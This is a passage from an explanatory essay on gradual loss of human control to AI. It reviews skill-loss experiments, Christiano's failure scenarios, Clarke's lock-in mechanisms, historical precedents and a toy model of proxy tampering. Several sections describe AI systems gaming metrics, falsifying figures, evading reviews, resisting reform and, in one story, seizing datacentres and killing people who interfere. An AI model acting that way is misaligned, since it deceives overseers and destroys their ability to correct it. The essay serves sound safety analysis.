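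The largest of the newer studies measured how often people gave up as well as how often they got answers wrong. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three randomized experiments. The assisted groups worked on fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, GPT-5 already had the solutions. The assistant then disappeared, without warning in the first experiment, and everyone was given three more questions to do alone, any of which they could skip without penalty.

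| Experiment (people analysed) | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with an assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing people before giving them any help. The effect on solving shrank but remained, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

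In that experiment, 61 percent of the assisted group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that the choice caused the difference.

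These effects appeared after 10 to 15 minutes of help, too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, which suggests that something other than a loss of ability is involved. Liu and colleagues propose that people come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than it did, and that without struggling they don't find out what they can manage. Participants earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, so a temporary dip in motivation could produce much of the result. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts a day, and daily use over years might make it larger or smaller.

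Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to separate using AI from letting it do the thinking. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The help was a simulated AI that revealed the correct position of one object in exchange for a small deduction from the participant's score, and the deduction was larger for one group than for the other. From the first phase to the last, people without help improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, compared with 1.66 for the group with the larger deduction and 1.32 for the group with the smaller one. The difference between the smaller-deduction and no-help groups was significant only under a lenient statistical test. All three groups had the same final accuracy, but the smaller-deduction group was slower.

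Once the researchers accounted for people's starting ability and how long they had worked on their own, the number of requests for help did not predict how much they improved, but the share of time they spent working before asking did. This fits the results for the hint-takers and the curious developers, although it too is a correlation. Wu and colleagues also cite research on chess in which the effects of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or only directed their attention.

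### Losing skills and never gaining them

Most of these experiments test whether people learn something new with AI, so they provide little evidence on whether experienced people lose existing skills. Liu and colleagues include a 2025 study of endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues in the evidence they describe as largely correlational. The study examined doctors' skills after exposure to AI in colonoscopy, without random assignment, so other changes in the clinics could explain its results.

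The experiments also don't show how AI affects skills across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure how people form skills, but not at the scale at which people now use AI. Usage data cover that scale, but they show people applying skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones. The paper explicitly does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. In the field, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a real difference in practice style between cohorts of elite learners. The difference is consistent with practice that relies on AI, but the paper's tests cannot establish that AI caused it.

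If the effect is real, it might show up first as a shortage of experts. Catalini and colleagues call one version of this the Missing Junior Loop. People become experts partly by doing routine work for years. If AI does that work, firms hire fewer beginners, and fewer people can later check what AI produces. Meanwhile, current experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. This is an economic model rather than a measurement, but it connects the two kinds of loss, because automating junior jobs moves work away from people immediately and leaves them less capable a generation later.

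### Approving what a machine has drafted

People in institutions can lose influence while keeping their skills and authority. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives examples from imperial China, where emperors held the right to decide but could not read everything that needed a decision. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs began by carrying urgent military orders. Over time they gained the power to put some reports ahead of others, which let them determine which problems the emperor treated as urgent, and they did not always need to falsify anything to do so.

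Niu's modern counterpart is software that finds and ranks documents, summarizes them and drafts a recommendation. Approving a polished draft takes an official much less work than checking the records, so relying on the draft is rational. The official still signs, but the software has made the judgement by choosing the evidence and framing the options. I would call this relative loss inside a single office, because the official may be able to judge any one case, but not two hundred in a day.

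The evidence that this is happening is thin. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for how fast their AI sectors grew. Those governments may have had fewer failures, or they may have dealt with failures internally, where the public couldn't see them. The comparison doesn't measure how much thought officials put into what they approve.

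Today, a person who sets up an AI system usually still has to understand the work it will do. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects this to change, because AI can also take over the task of understanding a domain and applying AI to it. Officials would then be approving drafts from a system that no colleague had adapted to the job. If they had also stopped practising the work, they would find it harder to take back.

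### When AI strengthens human reasoning

Most of the evidence that AI need not weaken human reasoning comes from the same experiments, in the results for the tutor with safeguards, the people who asked for hints and the developers who kept thinking for themselves. Debaters who practised with an AI coach also narrowed the machine's lead over them. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to help people master skills faster and discover talents they didn't know they had.

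Much of this evidence shows only that AI need not do harm, not that it helps. Hint-takers only matched the control group, and the huge gains during practice with the tutor did not lead to similar gains without it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, as if wearing an "exoskeleton", but lost the ability without it. They also cite an experiment with small businesses in Kenya, where advice from GPT-4 improved results for owners who were already doing well and worsened them for owners who weren't.

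Losing unaided skill may not matter where people will always have AI to help them. A doctor who reads scans better with AI makes better decisions, whatever she could do alone. But it matters for checking the AI. Anthropic writes in its summary of the developer trial that people still need the skills to catch errors and oversee systems in high-stakes settings. The trial's quiz tested these skills, including reading code and finding faults.

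Assistants that help people learn also have a harder time in the market. Most people in the second fractions experiment went straight for the answers, and FutureEd notes that Anthropic has reported many college students apparently doing the same. User ratings favour answers students like, whether or not they teach anything. Schools can test for learning and could buy assistants on that basis, but adults who ask a chatbot about a pension or an election are rarely tested on what they learned.

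Even a large improvement in human reasoning might only slow people's relative loss of influence. In the growth illustration, if AI helped people use their resources well enough to grow them by 5 percent a year instead of 3, they would control about 15 percent of the total after a century, instead of under 3 percent. To hold their share, they would have to grow their resources as fast as the proxy-driven systems do, which would require AI that pursues what people judge worthwhile as effectively as it pursues profit.

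## Why the errors might not be corrected

Even without outgrowing proxy-driven systems, people who are losing influence to them can change what the systems pursue, restrict what they may do, or take resources back, as the tax in the growth illustration would. OpenAI made this kind of repair within days when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The scenario in Part I becomes a catastrophe only if such repairs eventually fail permanently.

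### How a repair can hide the next failure

Suppose a city rewards an automated police service for a low number of complaints, then finds that the service has been making complaints hard to file. Officials can see what happened, so they reopen the complaint line and add a yearly survey of residents.

Some years later the city has hundreds of linked systems, and nobody can trace why the survey improved while something else got worse. Officials start trying out rule changes and keeping those that are followed by fewer scandals. But the number of scandals is also a proxy, so officials will keep rules that hide abuse as readily as rules that prevent it. In this way, repair comes to require "its own trial and error", as *What failure looks like* puts it.

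In his interview with Filan, Christiano describes the same problem with an employee who cares only about performance reviews. The employee fakes numbers to do well in a weekly review. The employer finds out a week later and from then on marks down anything that looks bad within a month. An employee who can foresee the later check stops faking numbers and does useful work. So far, people have been able to fix every failure they have observed by judging the system over a longer period.

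The remedy doesn't catch deceptions that surface after the review period. If reviews look back three years, a system whose deceptions surface after four years gets the same reviews as an honest one. In Christiano's worst case, the systems make sure that people never find out, or find out only after losing control of the reviews.

He gives a similar example from training. A system that runs a warehouse replaces the delivery data with flattering numbers, and people catch it and add the episode to its training data as an example of bad behaviour. The system could learn from this to concentrate on deliveries, or to stop people from recording such an episode next time.

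Christiano was unconvinced by arguments that people would never get evidence of the failures, because some badly motivated systems would probably cheat in small, obvious ways instead of waiting for a large prize. He worries more about how people would respond. They may dismiss a warning by saying they have already fixed that fault. Those who do worry may have nothing definite to ask for beyond using less AI, and a company can reply that a less careful rival would take its place. *What failure looks like* adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them.

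The argument is weaker if people can inspect a system instead of waiting for its results. Clarke thinks officers who tampered with CompStat's figures were liable to be caught because human institutions are fairly easy to interpret, whereas machine learning systems are not. Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments, saying machine learning systems are far more interpretable than humans. He said replacing individual employees with them therefore shouldn't make misconduct harder to find, although replacing a whole institution with one system might. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that anyone can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to learn why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

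Shah expected that, during the period when people could still prevent failure, AI systems would mostly replace individuals and communicate in ordinary language. Clarke accepted that this fits Part I better. But he doubted that institutions staffed by AI would keep their human structure, since competition could favour a design that people find harder to follow.

### Clarke's five mechanisms

People may also notice a failure and still not fix it. Clarke lists five mechanisms that could keep a bad situation in place.

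Collective action problems arise when each actor does better by using a system that harms everyone in the long run. Clarke's example is American police departments that use predictive algorithms biased against people of colour. A chief with a limited budget and a target for reported crime does better buying the cheap algorithm than hiring extra staff to think about fairness. If she gives it up and reported crime rises, her career suffers. Shah wasn't sure that this was a mistake, since people who considered the long term might still prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with biased officers. Clarke agreed but added that using the algorithm now might entrench it or set a precedent for worse ones.

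Regulatory capture occurs when people who profit from the systems influence the regulators meant to restrain them. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules after problems with user data and misinformation in the 2016 election.

Reasonable people disagree about whether anything is wrong because the situation is genuinely ambiguous. Those who think things are going well can point to rising figures, while their opponents may have only a vague sense that life is not as good as it could be. The disagreement also makes collective action harder, because people rarely make sacrifices together for a problem whose seriousness they dispute.

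Dependency and deskilling make the errors too hard to correct. Clarke asks readers to imagine research showing that electricity will eventually make the future worse than it would otherwise have been. He expects people would modify the grid and try to refute the research, but would be unlikely to give up electricity, since that would at least badly destabilize society. If AI did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies would probably close most medical and law schools, and then nobody could take the work back. The experiments on skill loss make this somewhat more plausible, though they lasted only minutes or months.

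The last mechanism is opposition from the systems themselves. In its mild form, the systems do so well on their measures that people see no reason to intervene. In its stronger form, a system resists reform because reform would lower its score. Clarke thinks the form of opposition would depend on how general the systems are. A police system that only has to minimize complaints by the end of the day would not campaign to change public opinion, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents' attention among different issues or cut funding for research into better-aligned AI.

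Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that AI would stay narrow. Anyone who wants economic, political or military gain has a reason to build systems that can plan over long periods, even if everyone would be safer without them.

According to Clarke, collective action problems, regulatory capture and ambiguity explain delay, while dependency and opposition explain how the delay could become permanent. Shah also gave dependency and opposition as his reasons for expecting lock-in. The case for permanence therefore rests mainly on the two mechanisms with the least direct evidence from AI so far. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, warns that a system that maximizes a fixed objective could try to get around people's corrections. But the paper acknowledges that, on an optimistic reading, its results show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that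 they are likely.

### New Zealand and other precedents

Clarke's closest precedent is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had a great deal of influence over the country's future, though no single event accounts for the change.

The British offered guns and metal tools in exchange for land. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars between Māori tribes. The trade also made the Māori richer at first, and most early contact was peaceful. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. But the prices were very low. In 1848, by Clarke's figures, the British bought over 30 percent of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. More land allowed more settlers to come and dominate an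 economy based on farming. Once the British were established, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more land under an 1863 act, and fought the Māori who resisted.

Clarke also discusses the agricultural revolution and climate change. The table shows which mechanisms he finds in each case.

| Mechanism | New Zealand | Agricultural revolution | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
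| Collective action | Each tribe needed guns because its rivals had them | Farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers | Companies that gave up fossil fuels would lose out to those that kept them |
| Regulatory capture | | | Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU from 2010 |
| Genuine ambiguity | Trade made the Māori richer at first | | Scientists reached consensus only in the 1990s |
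| Dependency and deskilling | | Larger populations could not live by foraging, and people lost the skills | |
| Opposition | The British confiscated land and went to war | | |

New Zealand resembles Part I in that the Māori lost relative influence while gaining in absolute terms. But the British came from an established state with an army and its own goals, whereas the systems in Part I begin as products that people build, own and can switch off. The comparison is therefore more useful for understanding how a society can give up its position through a series of reasonable trades than for predicting whether AI would behave like a colonial power.

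Clarke calls his precedents "far from decisive evidence". He chose cases where the mechanisms had operated, and suggests future work should look for cases where they did not.

### Three objections from 2019

In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (December 2019), the LessWrong user grue_slinky doubted that the scenario was likely enough to worry about. grue_slinky raised three objections but said that none was decisive.

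One objection is that people have always found the limits of a new tool and not relied on it beyond them. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way of solving a large class of optimization problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer chose. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. According to the critique, people likewise used computers in general for the problems they suited, and didn't stop caring about love, honour or justice.

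Dantzig, however, could see the vinegar in his computer's diet before anyone followed it. One reply to the critique pointed out that early algorithms only gave advice, which people could ignore, whereas the systems in Part I act on their own and make subtler mistakes. Another estimated that AI would make up perhaps more than 90 percent of the economy in the scenario, which has almost no historical precedent. The English waiting-time target is also a less reassuring case than the vinegar, because the problem was not visible in the figures.

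The critique also argued that if the scenario were real, signs of it should already be visible, because companies had deployed a lot of machine learning by 2019. Defenders answered that AI still had little economic effect, and offered two early signs. One was the dispute over bias in algorithms, which exists partly because nobody can measure fairness. The other was the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms make people's views more extreme because extreme people click more predictably. The commenter who cited this claim had argued with Russell about it, and said the AI researcher Yann LeCun had reported that Facebook changed its algorithm some time before.

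The evidence is much better now that researchers have trained models on human approval and watched them learn to mislead people. Engineers also find the problem in ordinary products. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes seven kinds of failure in AI agents used by businesses, including convergence on a proxy. In one case, good short-term metrics hid the problem for one to two weeks, partly because nobody was monitoring how varied the outputs were.

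The engineers did find the problem, though, so these cases fit the early stage of Part I, in which proxies go wrong and people repair them. They don't show repairs failing permanently, and they could hardly do so while people still run most of the economy.

The third objection is that there is no clear reason to single out measurement. Machine learning in 2019 also needed huge datasets and was poor at working out causes, and one could tell a similar story about each of these weaknesses. For example, AI might transform the study of individual markets but not of whole economies, which produce too little data. A commenter replied that deep learning would probably overcome the other limits, and that learning to do what people mean instead of what they measure was the most likely to fail.

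Measurement problems are also harder to detect than the other limits. A system that lacks data or misjudges causes tends to do badly on its tests, so its developers can see what to fix, but a system that pursues the wrong measure does well. Developers can raise its scores for years without noticing the problem, unless they look at something other than the score.

### Why not replace the systems later?

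In 2021 Ngo asked Christiano why people could not keep working on alignment during the whimper and replace the deployed systems with better-aligned ones. Ngo suggested one possible answer, that the systems would prevent their own replacement.

Christiano put less weight on resistance. He said people might keep working on the problem and keep failing, because it is very hard or because they never make a large and competent effort. He thought it plausible that even if the world spent a billion dollars a year on alignment, most of the work would be irrelevant and progress would be very slow.

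His most important reason was that change would be speeding up. He thought it quite plausible that massive investment would not begin until five to ten years before a technological singularity, when growth becomes too fast for people to follow. In the interview with Filan, he guessed that getting from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete would take one to five years. If people have to learn from mistakes to fix these errors, they would have time for only a few rounds of correction.

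Christiano thought that waiting until growth had settled down would not help. People might then try to replace the systems and fail, or everything might look fine to them because they had permanently lost the ability to see or act in the wider world. He also doubted that they would resist much. When Filan asked him what failure would look like, he described the world gradually drifting off course, with violent conflict more likely only if people were really unhappy and pushed back.

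This reply explains how replacement could fail, but it assumes that people don't solve alignment, which Christiano considered the less likely outcome. It also assumes that AI speeds up the economy more than it speeds up the work of checking and repairing AI. Clarke was unsure whether faster progress would make correction easier or harder. If climate change had shown its effects faster, people might have acted together sooner. With AI, though, the first serious warning could come too late to help, and if change were slow, warnings might not appear or people might ignore them. On balance, he guessed that faster progress was worse, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

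### Climate change and the ozone layer

Climate change and ozone depletion are two global problems that people debated openly, with official scientific assessments of both. The results were very different.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported in October 2026 that greenhouse gas emissions were an estimated 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), that was about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference too small to show whether emissions have peaked. UNEP expects current policies to lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. It says warming will now exceed 1.5°C, the lower goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement, at least temporarily. On the best path it still considers possible, emissions would fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. The latest national pledges, if fully carried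 out, would cut them by 11 to 15 percent.

People have corrected some of the error. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for about 4°C of warming, according to the newspaper Dawn. In a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP says that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts and that climate policies have had real effects on emissions. But the delay has made the remaining error harder to correct. Returning to 1.5°C would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly eight years of emissions. UNEP is unsure that anyone can do this.

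Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists first described the hole over Antarctica in 1985 (Deutschlandfunk, *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten*, 2026), and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out such chemicals. Every country has ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The amount of ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the hole appeared.

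If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the official 2022 assessment. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. Single years are a poor guide to the recovery because the weather also affects the hole. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO's September 2026 bulletin. The 2026 hole was about 5 million square kilometres larger than average for mid-September, after a sharp fall in temperature high above the South Pole, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026).

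The quality of the discussion may explain part of the difference, since oil companies lobbied heavily and some people still deny that the climate problem exists. But several other things differed too.

CFCs had a limited number of uses, which Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) lists as refrigerators, air conditioners, fire extinguishers and spray cans. Countries have now withdrawn 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances from use. Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas makes up about 69 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP: New country climate plans 'barely move needle'*, and cutting it means rebuilding the whole economy's energy supply. Fossil fuels look like a clear case of dependency, though Clarke doesn't list dependency among the causes of delay on climate change.

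Manufacturers could also replace CFCs with other chemicals without changing what a refrigerator does for its owner. But some of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, are strong greenhouse gases, so governments agreed to reduce those as well in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. WMO reports that 164 parties have ratified it, and expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Governments were correcting a problem caused by an earlier fix, which Christiano expects to become too hard.

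The incentives to join differed as well. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the controlled substances with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing that trade. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement faces no comparable penalty, and the United States has left. US emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

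On most of these points, an economy run largely by AI would resemble the climate case more than the ozone case. AI would be in nearly everything, giving it up would be expensive, and a country that did so alone would fall behind. An AI treaty with trade penalties might give countries more reason to join, but their economies would still depend on AI.

Both environmental problems could also be measured independently, an advantage that the world of Part I would lack. Instruments can measure ozone and temperature whatever the chemical and oil industries would prefer, and the atmosphere does not adapt to improve the readings. In that world, if people asked whether police systems were really keeping them safe, much of their evidence would come from those systems or others like them.

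Even the repair of the ozone layer was slow compared with Christiano's timetable. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, 13 years before the Montreal Protocol, and levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica did not peak until about 13 years after it.

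## Whether the outcome needs corrupted communication

Suppose the world of Part I had instruments as independent as those that measure ozone, and its people argued about the readings in good faith. Whether they would still lose control of their future depends on how much honesty we assume.

### Honest talk, honest measures and honest advice

Take the city that rewards its automated police service for a low number of complaints.

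If communication were honest, chatbots wouldn't confirm residents' false suspicions to earn a thumbs-up, and campaigns wouldn't send each voter a different story. But the police service could still make complaints hard to file, so residents might discuss false figures in good faith.

Honest measurement gives residents correct figures. Every complaint is counted, and auditors report what they find. Residents may still not know whether the police treat people fairly, because the city has no measure of fairness.

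Honest advice adds AI systems that answer such questions truthfully and competently. A resident could ask whether a different policy would make the city better in 20 years, and she would get the best answer available, including considerations she hadn't thought to ask about.

### Neglect and tampering in a toy model

A toy model can show how much harm honest measures might prevent. It is only an illustration, and its functions are invented.

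The police service has one unit of effort. It spends m on answering reported crimes, which the city measures, u on earning residents' trust, which the city doesn't measure, and k on tampering with the figures, so m + u + k = 1. The reported score is

m + 3k,

so tampering raises the score three times as fast as police work does. The true value to residents is

√m + √u.

The square roots mean that the first hours spent on either job do more good than later ones. The last column of the table replaces this formula with √(m·u), in which neither job is worth anything without the other.

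| What the service does | m | u | k | Reported score | True value, √m + √u | True value, √(m·u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves residents as well as possible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| Maximizes its score, tampering blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Maximizes its score, tampering allowed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first formula, neglect lowers the value to residents by 0.41 and tampering removes the remaining 1.00, so honest measures would save most of the value. Under the second formula they would save nothing, because neglect has already destroyed all the value before tampering starts. Real cases lie between the two. If trust merely makes policing more pleasant, quick responses can partly make up for its absence. But if nobody trusts the police enough to act as a witness, quick responses may achieve very little.

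Growth widens the difference between the two formulas. If the service had twice as much effort to spend and put all of it into measured work, the first formula would give √2, or 1.41, the same as the best use of the original effort. Residents of a fast-growing city could therefore be better off than before even if the police ignored half of what they wanted. Under the second formula, no amount of growth would help as long as all the effort went into measured work.

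However, a small protected share helps a great deal. If a rule reserved a tenth of the effort for earning trust, and tampering were blocked, the second formula would give 0.3 instead of 0, or 60 percent of the best possible result. But somebody has to know that trust is being neglected, and the service's honest score won't show this, because it doubles from 0.5 to 1 as the service moves from the best split to pure measured work.

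The model leaves out rivals and repairs. The value of 3 is arbitrary, but any value above 1 would make pure tampering the highest-scoring strategy.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, arrive at a similar division by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires being able to choose and revise goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts whose own goals fit the overall one. False figures mainly damage the sensing, which can also fail without any falsehood if an indicator lags or is too coarse. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it, since enough disruption could cause the loss. Their framework doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, but it does show that preventing false figures would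 protect only part of what control requires.

### Testing each step

The table covers the steps of Part I and then Clarke's five lock-in mechanisms. It assumes honest talk and honest measures, but no honest advice. The verdicts are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Step or mechanism | Role of corrupted communication | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy goals improve faster than hard ones | Independent | Trial and error works for profit as well as for persuasion |
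| Proxies stop serving their goals | Makes it worse | Neglect |
| Human reasoning steers a shrinking share | Independent | Proxy-driven resources still grow faster |
| Repairs become too hard for people | Makes it worse | True readings from systems that nobody can follow |
| States that slow down fall behind | Independent | Rivals still outgrow them |
| Advisers and legislatures hide the problem | Needed | People may overlook the problem, but nobody hides it |
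| Collective action problems | Makes them worse | Each side still gains by going on alone |
| Regulatory capture | Makes it worse | Money, jobs and threats to leave |
| Genuine ambiguity | Makes it worse | Honest disagreement about things nobody measures |
| Dependency and deskilling | Independent | People know they can't manage without the systems |
| Opposition from the systems | Makes it worse | Systems that outspend reformers or are too useful to give up |

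Corrupted communication is needed only for the step in which investors and citizens are misled by their own advisers and legislatures. Without that step, investors could still overrate their influence, because effective control over resources is hard to measure. But nobody would be trying to hide this from them, so a journalist or a sceptical shareholder might discover the mistake.

Complexity can make repairs fail even without deception. In his talk, Christiano points out that AI systems could have seen far more data about their field than any human has, think very quickly, and exist in large numbers. People who get an accurate reading from a network of such systems learn that something has changed, but not what to do about it.

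A country that slows down would be poorer even by accurate figures. Christiano adds in *What failure looks like* that appearing prosperous is one of the easy goals the system optimizes for, so the countries that press ahead might look richer than they are. Even without this exaggeration, citizens of the cautious country would see their neighbours' incomes rising, and its generals would see those neighbours arming.

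Collective action problems don't come from ignorance, since two governments can both know that a race is dangerous and each still prefer to run it. But the usual solution is an agreement that both can check, and honest measures make checking easier. Tom Davidson, a critic of the gradual disempowerment argument, explains in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that one country's AI can't confirm that another's will keep its commitments without inspecting the other's code and training data. The other country won't allow that, because it can't trust the inspector either. If honest measures solved this problem, a treaty would be much more likely.

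Honest communication would also weaken the systems' opposition to reform. A system protecting its score couldn't invent a scandal about a reformer or hide what it was doing, though it could still fund the reformer's opponents.

So people could lose the ability to steer without anyone deceiving them. But even if each step can happen without deception, the whole sequence might not. Without deception, the steps that become weaker are mostly those about repair and lock-in, which have to hold for the loss to be permanent.

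### A competent society with good sensors

Christiano later wrote a story that nearly tests this. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), he assumed that society handles AI more competently than he expected, that alignment is somewhat harder, and that the outcome is worse. He guessed that the story was around the 10th to 20th percentile on each. "Outer" alignment roughly means giving a system an objective that captures what people want, and in this story the systems pursue the objectives people train them on.

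AI begins by running factories, investing money and designing weapons. People soon can't judge a factory design or an investment argument, so they judge by results. Early failures include a financial adviser putting a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme and a factory colluding with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In another, during a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, then corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine.

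People fix all of these problems. They penalize an adviser when a fraud comes to light, replace false audit figures with correct ones, and check on the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and add so many cameras that nobody can tamper with one unnoticed. For a long time the measures are accurate. People are healthier, better educated and happier in every way they can measure, and AI tutors help them follow what is happening.

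People understand less and less of what is happening. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Company heads sound well informed because their AI assistants supply the talking points. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would give up its military position, and good forecasts show this. At first, watchdogs warn of real dangers and their warnings lead to reforms, but later people can't tell the real warnings from the false ones. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand, while other auditors always report that all is well. Investigators who take a factory apart can't work out what the machines are for.

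The machines do not corrupt the sensors, seize the datacentres or replace the incoming data with false reports that all is well until the end. They stop or kill anyone who interferes.

In this story, people lose their understanding before they lose accurate measurements, and by the time the sensors fail, nobody has been able to steer the world for some time. The loss of control is comfortable until the corruption makes it deadly. If the sensors could never fail, people would presumably end up safe and prosperous by every measure but unable to change where the world was going, much like the milder ending that Clarke thought Christiano had in mind for Part I.

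The watchdogs are harder to classify. Their warnings can become useless without any of them lying, so the failure can happen even with honest communication and accurate measurements. People lack a trustworthy adviser to tell them which frightening story is true, a question no sensor can settle. They never had such an adviser, but they managed as long as they could work out the answer themselves.

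The story is weaker evidence than its detail suggests, because Christiano built it to end badly. He sets most of it within about three years, and thinks a much slower change would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. He also doubts that society would be as competent as it is in the story. He thinks fraud and theft by AI would probably cause chaos much earlier, which would make corrupted information a bigger part of the failure.

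In the comments, Christiano stressed that every machine in the story is misaligned. He was not describing helpful machines whose good intentions fail because of how they interact. Kulveit and his co-authors think something close to that second scenario could also happen.

### Losing influence without deceit

Kulveit and colleagues first ask why economies and governments serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also by being needed. Pay for labour has been about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of it. Firms therefore have to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order.

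If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and guards the ministries, governments lose much less by ignoring people, even though people keep their votes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. They also write that institutions could drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its local instructions.

Manipulation isn't part of any of the paper's six core claims and comes in mainly through culture. According to the paper, beliefs and customs that badly harmed a community tended to disappear in the past when that community lost out to others, which limited how harmful they could become. This limit weakens if AI systems can create and spread ideas without human hosts. AI could also find psychological weak points faster than people learn to guard them. Without manipulation, the paper's economic and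 political arguments would still hold, though they would reinforce each other less.

A second source, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. Its flowchart runs from wide use of AI to people losing their jobs and being unable to afford basic needs, with no deception along the way. But the paper bases the flowchart on an existing scenario of gradual disempowerment, so the flowchart shows how others understand the argument without testing it.

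Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still. If communication were honest, the argument about public opinion would mostly no longer apply, but companies could still lobby, and each country would still face pressure not to fall behind the others.

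Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this leaves out how societies behave. He reads both Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh as showing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only reinforce the danger. He expects people to interpret a new technology, organize for and against it, and redirect it, sometimes before it arrives. He borrows a metaphor from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The "social singularity" of his title is the upheaval that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause on its own.

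This objection is strongest when communication is intact. People who could see and agree that their influence was shrinking would have reason to fight while they still had votes, savings and human police officers. But fighting might not correct the error. Jedlička argues only that the future might branch, reverse or change abruptly, which allows for bad outcomes. He also points out that sincere beliefs can do harm. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails.

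Kulveit and colleagues consider protest, but expect that a state with AI surveillance and automated forces could predict unrest and shut it down. This takes force rather than deceit, but it works only once the automation is in place, and an informed public would have had a long time to act before then. Without deception, the scenario therefore depends on people seeing the danger early and going ahead anyway, as they have with climate change. The most plausible reason they would do so is rivalry between states.

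### Honest advice and the premise of the story

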